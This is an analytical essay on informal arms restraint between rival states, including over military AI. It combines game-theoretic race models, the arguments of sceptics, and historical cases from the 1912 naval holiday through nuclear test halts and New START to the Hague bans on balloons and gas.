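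A government with military AI might begin by announcing a six-month halt to one series of drone-swarm tests. The halt would have to be one that its rival could see and cared about. If the rival stopped testing in return, the government could still doubt its reasons. A state about to gain a decisive lead would find it harder to make such steps believable, a problem that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models.

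This depends on each side reading the other correctly. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation under several kinds of uncertainty in *Arms Races and Cooperation*. A rival may misrepresent what it is doing, and intelligence may miss part of it. Even an accurate report can be hard to interpret, since a government might idle a data centre as a concession or because the cooling has failed. A government may also not fully control its own programmes, so a laboratory might break a limit the government meant to keep.

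Small risks of error add up quickly. If each of two rivals had a 5 per cent chance every month of mistaking innocent activity for cheating, they would have a 29 per cent chance of getting through a year without a false alarm. A rule of arming permanently after the first apparent violation would probably fail for this reason alone. A more forgiving rule would survive more mistakes, but it would let a real cheater get away with more.

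### Races for a dangerous technology

Repetition helps much less if both sides expect somebody to win the race permanently. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams building the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity for each other, from 0 if they don't care who succeeds to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

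For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know both. It is highest when both know both because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity reduces the 33 and 42 per cent risks to about 19 and 23 per cent. More teams usually mean more risk.

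Tacit restraint depends on states watching each other, which would itself be risky if information always made races more dangerous. But in the model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in a race between two states for a military technology. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Public information is therefore usually safer than private information.

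Their version seems closer to real research, in which the better-funded laboratory does not always succeed first. They illustrate it with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay, but nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

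The United States and China look more like the dangerous case, if McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Still, for tacit restraint to work, each state needs to know whether its rival has broken a limit, which is different from knowing how good the rival's best model is. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because someone who can see what a data centre is training will probably learn both.

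Racers in these two models choose how careful to be, but they cannot call off the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, adds the option to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. If the harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small enough and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, they may be in an assurance game, where each pauses only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

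Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, yet the paper concedes that room for one currently appears limited. The result is even less encouraging for most military AI, because a faulty targeting system could kill many people without threatening the state that built it.

### The case against restraint

Two papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that limits on arms would mostly restrain the United States. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), by a former Pentagon official, is mainly about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) applies similar arguments to AI. Both papers mainly oppose formal agreements, but most of their arguments apply at least as strongly to informal restraint,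 because it has fewer safeguards.

Skeptics expect rivals to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg think China would ignore any limit at home while the rule of law made the United States comply, and Trachtenberg cites a long record of Soviet and Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman (2021) reply in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that arms control has never rested on blind trust. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it and the United States still agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987. The repeated game does not assume honesty either, since each state in it would cheat if it benefited from doing so. The legal difference between the United States and China also matters less before a treaty exists, because no law would oblige the United States to keep holding back once it saw China arming.

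But it would have to see this first. A satellite can photograph a radar station, but Dodge and Hochberg write that the same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no change that an inspector could find. (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They are right about models, but they go too far when they say the same of computing power. They also want Washington to deny China advanced chips, though they concede that current controls leak. A government that can track chips well enough to do that can probably count at least some of them.

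The example of Germany after the First World War raises a different problem. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. This problem remains unresolved, and it is probably worse for informal restraint, because allies who want to avoid a confrontation can always say that nobody agreed what counted as a violation.

A deeper objection is that rivals want advantage rather than stability, but wanting an advantage does not rule out restraint. Trachtenberg argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in agreements that would preserve it. Dodge and Hochberg add that China is behind in AI and would gain by slowing the leader down. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each state would most like to be the only one that arms, and both can still hold back if the game is repeated.

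Mutual restraint is ruled out if the rival prefers an arms race, perhaps because it expects to win. R is then greater than C, so the right-hand side of the condition above is greater than 1, and no discount factor is high enough, however quickly anyone detects cheating. The papers do not establish that China has this preference. If China would benefit from slowing everyone down, it might well prefer a mutual halt to a race. Dodge and Hochberg's advice that America should go "as quickly as possible" is better evidence of an American preference for racing, and a Chinese strategist could quote it as a reason not to hold back.

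A state cannot learn from theory what its rival wants, and it can err in either direction. Jervis himself warned that people who understand the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as the British did with Hitler. Trachtenberg borrows a bleak conclusion from the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is least needed. Egel and Vaynman answer that the 1987 missile treaty came out of tense negotiations. But they also say that Soviet leaders had become less worried about secrecy by then, which made inspections easier to accept. That weakens their answer, because some political change may have to come before an agreement.

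Trachtenberg's remaining complaint is that American restraint has not led others to restrain themselves. American officials hoped that the 1972 treaty banning nationwide missile defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build large offensive forces, but the Soviet Union then carried out its largest build-up of those forces. The build-up did not violate the treaty, which limited defences, but it shows that a rival can keep to a limit and still build weapons it does not cover. A state could do the same under all the current limits on military AI.

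Restraint can also look like weakness. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that a government which seems too eager for limits invites its rival to demand political concessions. Osgood's procedure carries this risk because it starts with a public offer. Small steps limit the damage, and a government can stop if its rival doesn't reciprocate. But Weisiger also doubts that leaders see much danger in going without limits. He notes that the threat of nuclear war did not become vivid until the Cuban Missile Crisis. He wrote before the false intelligence report that nearly set off a war in the spring of 2026. Since then, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents but not on limits to their forces.

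Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, tools and talent. This avoids relying on Chinese promises, but a bigger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up. Between bitter enemies, however, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research. If China is as hostile as Dodge and Hochberg believe, denying it these resources could push it to field systems before they are safe.

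*The IAEA Solution* models a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself under some conditions, because each side loses something if it ends. Dodge and Hochberg would counter with the example of Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in other countries' weapons programmes. This objection is serious for AI because most of the discoveries a leader could offer would also be useful to an army.

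## How did restraint before treaties fare with earlier weapons?

Rivals seldom limit their weapons by agreement. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven a decade worldwide. Wars between states have been only slightly less common. The count overstates how often rivals agree, because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. It leaves out unilateral halts and unwritten restraint. The evidence on those comes from a few well-documented cases, mostly involving nuclear weapons.

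### The naval holiday that never began

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany raced to build dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, suggested in the House of Commons that both countries take a holiday from starting new ones in 1913. Britain based its building programme on Germany's, so he could promise that if Germany skipped three ships, Britain would skip five. Compliance would have been easy to check because a battleship took two years or more to build and was hard to hide, and the German parliament approved the funding in public.

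Kaiser Wilhelm II replied privately that such arrangements were possible only between allies, and that spring his government won approval for a larger fleet. Churchill repeated the idea in 1913. In Manchester that October, he offered to delay four British ships for twelve months if Germany delayed two. Germany did not accept. German critics objected that a year without orders would idle the shipyards, and other navies would have gone on building. The offer would also have preserved Britain's lead, which Germany had built its fleet to reduce.

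Dodge and Hochberg expect the side that is behind to welcome a pause because it slows the leader, but Germany was behind and refused one. Neither side paused, although the race had eased somewhat by 1914 because Germany was moving money to its army. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did impose a ten-year holiday on building battleships, but its parties were five victors of the First World War, and most of the German fleet had by then been sunk at Scapa Flow.

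### The nuclear test halt of 1958 and Kennedy's pledge

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, shortly after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with the series they were about to begin. That summer a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a ban would open, and Britain joined him. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, set off two more bombs in the first days of November before it stopped too.

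The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost 34 months without a written agreement. Each side listened for explosions with seismometers and sent up aircraft to collect radioactive dust. These methods worked well for large explosions in the open air and poorly for small ones underground. The governments also had not agreed on what counted as a test. With Eisenhower's approval, scientists at Los Alamos ran dozens of experiments that released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, on the view that these were too small to count.

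The promises weakened before the halt ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and two days later it did. By the end of the year it had set off more than fifty bombs, including the largest ever tested, at about 50 megatons.

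No country can prepare a test series like that in two days, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while the halt was in force. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet resumption was the kind of breakout that rivals fear, and monitoring that could detect an explosion gave little warning of the preparations. The United States came to no great harm because seven months was not long enough for the Soviet lead to become decisive.

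In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", and announced talks in Moscow. Khrushchev, who had insisted on a ban covering all tests, accepted a partial one in early July. The American, British and Soviet governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests with its own instruments. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

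Kennedy's pledge resembles the steps Osgood recommended a year earlier, and it may well have helped bring about the treaty. But both countries had completed large test series and had already stopped testing in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, so the United States gave up little by making it. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both leaders. The treaty did not slow weapons development much, since the two countries moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before.

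### Nixon renounces biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. His stated reason was that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had little use for them. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries.

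A treaty followed quickly. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to separate them, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

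Around 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, to develop biological weapons in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, starting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

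The American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted for more than half a century, largely because it never depended on Soviet behaviour. But it did not restrain the Soviet Union, partly because neither country could see whether the other had stopped. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat before he defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Ordinary laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, so even a state that had stopped could offer little proof. A state that stopped training targeting models would have much the same difficulty proving it.

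### Gorbachev stops alone

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times. President Ronald Reagan's administration declined, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that the United States needed to test to keep its own weapons modern and reliable. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet halt. In December 1986, Gorbachev announced that he would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

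Compliance was unusually easy to check. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This let American scientists monitor testing from Soviet soil, which the Soviet government had long resisted. The monitoring weakened the argument that nobody could verify a halt to testing, but it did not persuade the Reagan administration, which wanted to continue testing.

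The halt did not lead to a test ban at the time. The two governments opened talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1990 they agreed to measure each other's larger explosions on site. In December 1987 they also signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The halt may have helped Gorbachev seem sincere, but according to Vaynman, Reagan's advisers were still arguing at a meeting with Reagan in September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

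### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev did so on 5 October, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet commitments in January 1992. Both governments could act fast because they had no treaty to negotiate or ratify.

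The promises also came without inspections, so what Russia did is less certain. By most estimates, its tactical stock fell from well over ten thousand warheads to between one and two thousand. American officials have long doubted that Russia kept every promise. The United States kept far fewer warheads, and only about 100 of its tactical bombs remain in Europe, according to Federation of American Scientists estimates in Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026).

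No treaty has limited tactical nuclear weapons, and Russia's advantage in them now works against further restraint. In February 2026 the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno called it an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The Trump administration announced a nuclear review the next month, and new tactical weapons are among the options, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, which summarises a Foreign Affairs article. The largest informal reduction on record removed thousands of warheads, but 35 years later its lack of agreed numbers has become an argument for building new ones.

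### Test moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. Congress began the American moratorium by passing a law that suspended tests for nine months, and President Bill Clinton extended it. France tested until January 1996 and China until that July. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

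Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in January 1994 while China was still testing, and France broke its own moratorium in September 1995 to carry out six more tests. This differs from the account by Cleobury, who gives the treaty as an example of a moratorium preparing the way for a treaty and says all five permanent members of the Security Council halted their tests before negotiations began. The five did keep to their moratoria after the treaty failed to enter into force. India and Pakistan, which had not signed it, tested in 1998. North Korea, also a non-signatory, carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017 and is the only country known to have tested in this century.

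The treaty's organisation already runs a global network of sensors that would almost certainly detect any sizeable explosion that broke the moratorium. Very small explosions are harder to detect. In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a strict halt, which Russia denied. The United States also gave up less than it might seem, because it had carried out more than a thousand tests by 1992 and its laboratories could use that data and computer models to maintain the weapons. China's restraint is more remarkable because it had carried out only 45 tests.

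Cleobury writes that many people would like the five to renew their moratorium jointly and each promise not to be the first to test again, which is close to the formula Kennedy used in 1963. But the prospects have worsened. Interfax's *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации* quotes the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying in August 2026 that the Americans were ready to resume testing at any moment.

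### Pledges on satellites and missiles

Vice President Kamala Harris announced in April 2022 that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, the air or the sea. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The pledge was narrow and gave up little, which was an advantage after decades of failed treaty talks. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it remained free to keep the missiles and test them without hitting anything.

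More than thirty countries made the same promise, and that December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against. Cleobury says no country opposes the measure in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative. Debris would make a violation obvious. In the three years after the pledge, no country destroyed a satellite with a missile, but this proves little because such tests had already been years apart. No treaty has followed.

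The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a missile that violated it. Vladimir Putin then offered a moratorium, promising that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so there. NATO rejected the offer as not credible because its members believed that Russia had already deployed such missiles. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to fall under the treaty. This was hard to check because satellites can find a launcher but can't easily measure the range of the missile inside.

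In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Cleobury suggests that the strike might not have happened if Washington had accepted the moratorium. That seems doubtful, because the moratorium would have relied on a promise from a government that had already cheated on the treaty. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

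### After New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said he would respect the caps, so for its last three years the treaty worked much like a moratorium. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the limit on a large scale.

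On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that his offer did not cover the treaty's monitoring. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* calls this an explicit rejection.

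Russia's position shifted within a week. On 4 February its foreign ministry said that neither country was still bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations", according to WSOC-TV's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said he had reason to believe that Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. Liang adds that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Russia confirmed but American officials did not.

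The United States has made no matching promise, but it does not seem to have exceeded the limits either. Interfax reported estimates that it had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and 300 at bomber bases in February 2026. Their sum exceeds the treaty's cap of 1,550, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so the American total was probably within the cap. About 1,930 more warheads were in storage and could be loaded onto missiles and aircraft.

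The American armed forces have meanwhile kept their options open. On 3 March, a month after the treaty expired, the Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. Deployed Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each. In July, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, said in *Напоминание триады*, published by the Russian news service NSN, that the United States would probably enlarge its arsenal but had not yet decided to. In August, Ryabkov accused Washington of being ready to exceed the old limits, but not of having done so.

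Diplomacy has added very little. Putin said on 1 October that he was willing to return to talks, but Ryabkov said on 20 October that there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional meetings at international events, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

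By early December 2026, the United States and Russia were apparently both practising restraint, though only one had declared it. This restraint is fragile because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, which inspectors used to check. Both countries can load extra warheads fairly quickly, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that they will plan for the worst without an agreement. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that if Washington ignored the Russian offer and began to add warheads, Russia could quickly get ahead.

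### What explains which halts held?

Four explanations seem plausible: rivals could see whether the other side was complying, they gave up something of little military value, their forces were roughly equal, or their leaders' politics favoured restraint. The table gives a rough judgement on the three that are easier to assess.

| Restraint | Could rivals see it? | Value of what it gave up | Rough parity? | Result |
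|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Yes | High | No, Britain led | Never began |
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Mostly | High | No, the United States led | Matched, then collapsed |
| Atmospheric test pledge, 1963 | Yes | Low | No, the United States led | Treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low for the United States | Unclear | One side kept it, the other cheated |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Never matched |
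| Tactical withdrawals, 1991 | Partly | Low by then | No, Russia had more | Largely carried out |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | Yes, except tiny tests | Low for most | Not for China | Held |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | Low | Broadly | Kept, but not joined by Russia or China |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019–25 | Poorly | High | No, by NATO's account | Rejected, then dropped |
| New START caps since February 2026 | Partly | Moderate | Yes | No known breach so far |

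Visibility seems to help a halt last once both sides want one, but it did not produce restraint on its own. The two cases in which rivals could see least, biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles, involved cheating or strong suspicion of it. Neither Germany nor the Reagan administration held back, though Germany could have watched every British slipway and Reagan's officials knew that the Soviet test sites were inactive.

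Low military value fits the outcomes better than any other factor in the table. States gave up open-air tests once they could test underground, biological weapons once they had nuclear ones, and nuclear artillery once the Cold War was ending. This partly supports sceptics in the tradition of Colin Gray, since rivals gave up what they no longer wanted. But a weapon that one government doesn't want can still frighten its neighbours, and the withdrawals of 1991 took thousands of warheads out of the collapsing Soviet Union.

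The value of a weapon can also change. China kept its nuclear arsenal small for decades, though no agreement required it to. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that China is now expanding its missile force quickly, partly so that enough missiles would survive an American attack. Military AI looks more like nuclear testing in 1958 than biological weapons in 1969, because governments expect it to become more useful. The exceptions are uses that commanders do not want anyway, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

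Parity explains rather little. It was missing from the naval holiday, but also from the test halt of 1958 and Kennedy's pledge. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the American and Soviet nuclear competition, in which the rivals negotiated for decades, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which they never negotiated. It attributes the difference to how closely each arms race was tied to the rivals' wider political relationship, rather than to how they measured their forces against each other or how good their intelligence was. The study compares only two races and considers only negotiated restraint, so its support for this explanation is only suggestive.

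Tying an arms limit to wider politics can also hold restraint back, because rivals may lose the limit over a dispute that has nothing to do with weapons. The thaw after the Cuban crisis helped the test ban, but Russia stopped New START's transparency measures because of the war in Ukraine. Interfax reports that Ryabkov made new strategic talks depend on repairing the whole relationship with Washington.

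Perkovich argues that American presidents usually need the military's endorsement for a treaty and get it by agreeing to other weapons. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that arms talks were becoming a way to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Kennedy had made a similar bargain in 1963, when he promised his generals a vigorous programme of underground tests. An informal halt avoids the ratification vote, and so may avoid such concessions, but the next president can end it just as easily.

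Vaynman also looks to domestic politics, but she thinks turmoil can help. If a government is, say, 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it signs nothing. If a new leader or unrest in the rival country lowers that figure to 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth a try, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this risking, and the INF Treaty seems to fit. If the government is instead 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, an unwritten understanding is enough and inspections would not be worthwhile. If turmoil then makes it less sure, it will want the understanding in writing, with a modest exchange of information. She calls this hedging and thinks it is how informal understandings become lightly monitored agreements.

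The cases above contain no clear example of hedging. The 1991 withdrawals should have been one, since both governments were cooperative and Moscow was in great turmoil, yet nobody put them into a treaty. One contrary case does not refute a finding drawn from a much larger set of agreements, but it gives little reason to expect that an informal limit on military AI would grow into a treaty by itself. The United States and China also expect each other to cheat, which puts them at the start of the risking path. If Vaynman is right, they would need a political change in one country and then much closer monitoring than a moratorium usually includes.

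### Do moratoria work?

Critics of moratoria say that any government can revoke one at will. Cleobury replies that halts become harder to reverse the longer they last. The halt to nuclear testing supports this, but the Russian missile moratorium does not, since it ended in a day after six years. The difference is probably that many countries had come to depend on the halt to testing, while nobody had accepted the Russian offer.

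The critics also tend to overrate treaties. According to Perkovich, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 although Russia was complying with it. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in 2026, while the American moratorium on nuclear tests has outlasted all three. New START did provide information, which a moratorium usually does not. While its inspections lasted, each side could check how many warheads the other had loaded.

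Moratoria are less effective at persuading other countries to join. The four declared halts to producing fissile material have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty, and Cleobury notes that India, which supports a treaty, does not think its own moratorium would persuade them either. China, Pakistan and India have smaller stocks than the United States and Russia, so they would give up more by stopping. Germany saw a similar disadvantage in Churchill's offer.

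A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. Historians remember Kennedy's speech because a treaty followed within weeks, while few people have heard of the Soviet halt of March 1958, which the United States and Britain ignored for months. An offer that a rival turned down in private may have left no record outside an archive. Some successes are missing too, because governments rarely announce a decision not to build a weapon. The naval race between Britain and France went on for decades without any arms diplomacy, which is why it seldom appears in histories of arms control.

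## Is a weapon easier to limit before it is fielded?

Germany refused Churchill's naval holiday partly because it would have preserved Britain's lead in battleships. Before anyone has a weapon, there is no lead to preserve, which is one reason to think rivals should agree on limits early.

### Acting early or waiting

A state that bans a weapon it has never fielded has no arsenal to scrap or factory to close. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that its armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon, and no faction within them will lobby to keep it. Governments may also be unsure which of them would gain most from the weapon, so each might accept a ban to protect itself from the others.

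But uncertainty is also a reason to wait. A government that does not know what a weapon can do may want to keep the option in case the weapon turns out to win wars. It may also underestimate the harm. The full horror of gas and nuclear weapons became clear only after armies had used them. Diplomats also have to define a weapon that barely exists. They tend to describe the version they can imagine, and engineers may then build a different one.

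Scharre and Lamberth draw on the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons already widespread in armed forces tend to be hard to regulate, while the record for new weapons is mixed. Acting early therefore removes one obstacle to a limit, but others may remain.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order or making a crisis less stable. Military value matters most. The nuclear powers have kept their bombs even though most states have given up gas, which is less horrible.

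States also want to know that their rivals will hold back. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the same work, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

Whether a limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it in battle, whether rivals can check that they do, and how many states have to join. Complete bans have usually worked better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon against only some targets. The US-Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked for a time, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

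An early ban has some advantages by these criteria. Often only a few states can build a new weapon, so fewer need to agree. But clarity is harder to achieve, and nobody has yet tried to obey the rule in combat. Desirability is even harder to judge, because nobody knows the weapon's military value yet. The framework is therefore a limited guide to new weapons. The diplomats of 1899 had to guess the military value of gas and aircraft, which in hindsight was little for gas and a great deal for aircraft.

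### Balloons and gas at The Hague

At the 1899 Hague peace conference, governments agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons, which were still very crude weapons. When Austria sent explosive balloons against Venice in 1849, some blew back and exploded over its own forces. An American delegate, Captain Crozier, reported that balloons were too inaccurate to be of any "practical advantage" to the side using them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). He expected the technology to improve, so he proposed a ban of only five years. The ban also covered "other new methods" of a similar kind, which would have included aeroplanes. The Wright brothers first flew one in 1903, and the ban lapsed in 1905.

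By the second Hague conference in 1907, governments had a much better idea of who would gain from military aircraft. France, the leading air power, opposed extending the ban, and Germany and Russia, which were building airships, also declined to sign. Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, signed. France instead proposed forbidding the bombardment of undefended towns "by any means whatsoever", and this became part of the rules for land warfare.

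Neither Hague ban on aerial weapons bound Germany in the First World War, since the first had lapsed and Germany had never signed the second. Scharre and Lamberth's statement that Germany used airships despite the Hague prohibitions is therefore misleading about those bans. The rule on undefended towns did apply to Germany, but it was easy to evade. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city had defences. Air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people in the First World War, and both sides destroyed whole cities in the Second.

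Gas weapons were even less developed than balloons in 1899, when no army had an effective gas shell. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording left at least two gaps. It did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, because spreading gas was not their sole object, or gas released from cylinders, because that required no projectile.

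The United States refused to join. It doubted that restraining inventors was wise, or that countries at war would resist the temptation to break such an agreement. *The Two Hague Conferences*, a 1908 history, reports that the head of the US delegation, Andrew White, was unhappy with this position. He wrote in his diary that gas bombs might kill large numbers of civilians in towns.

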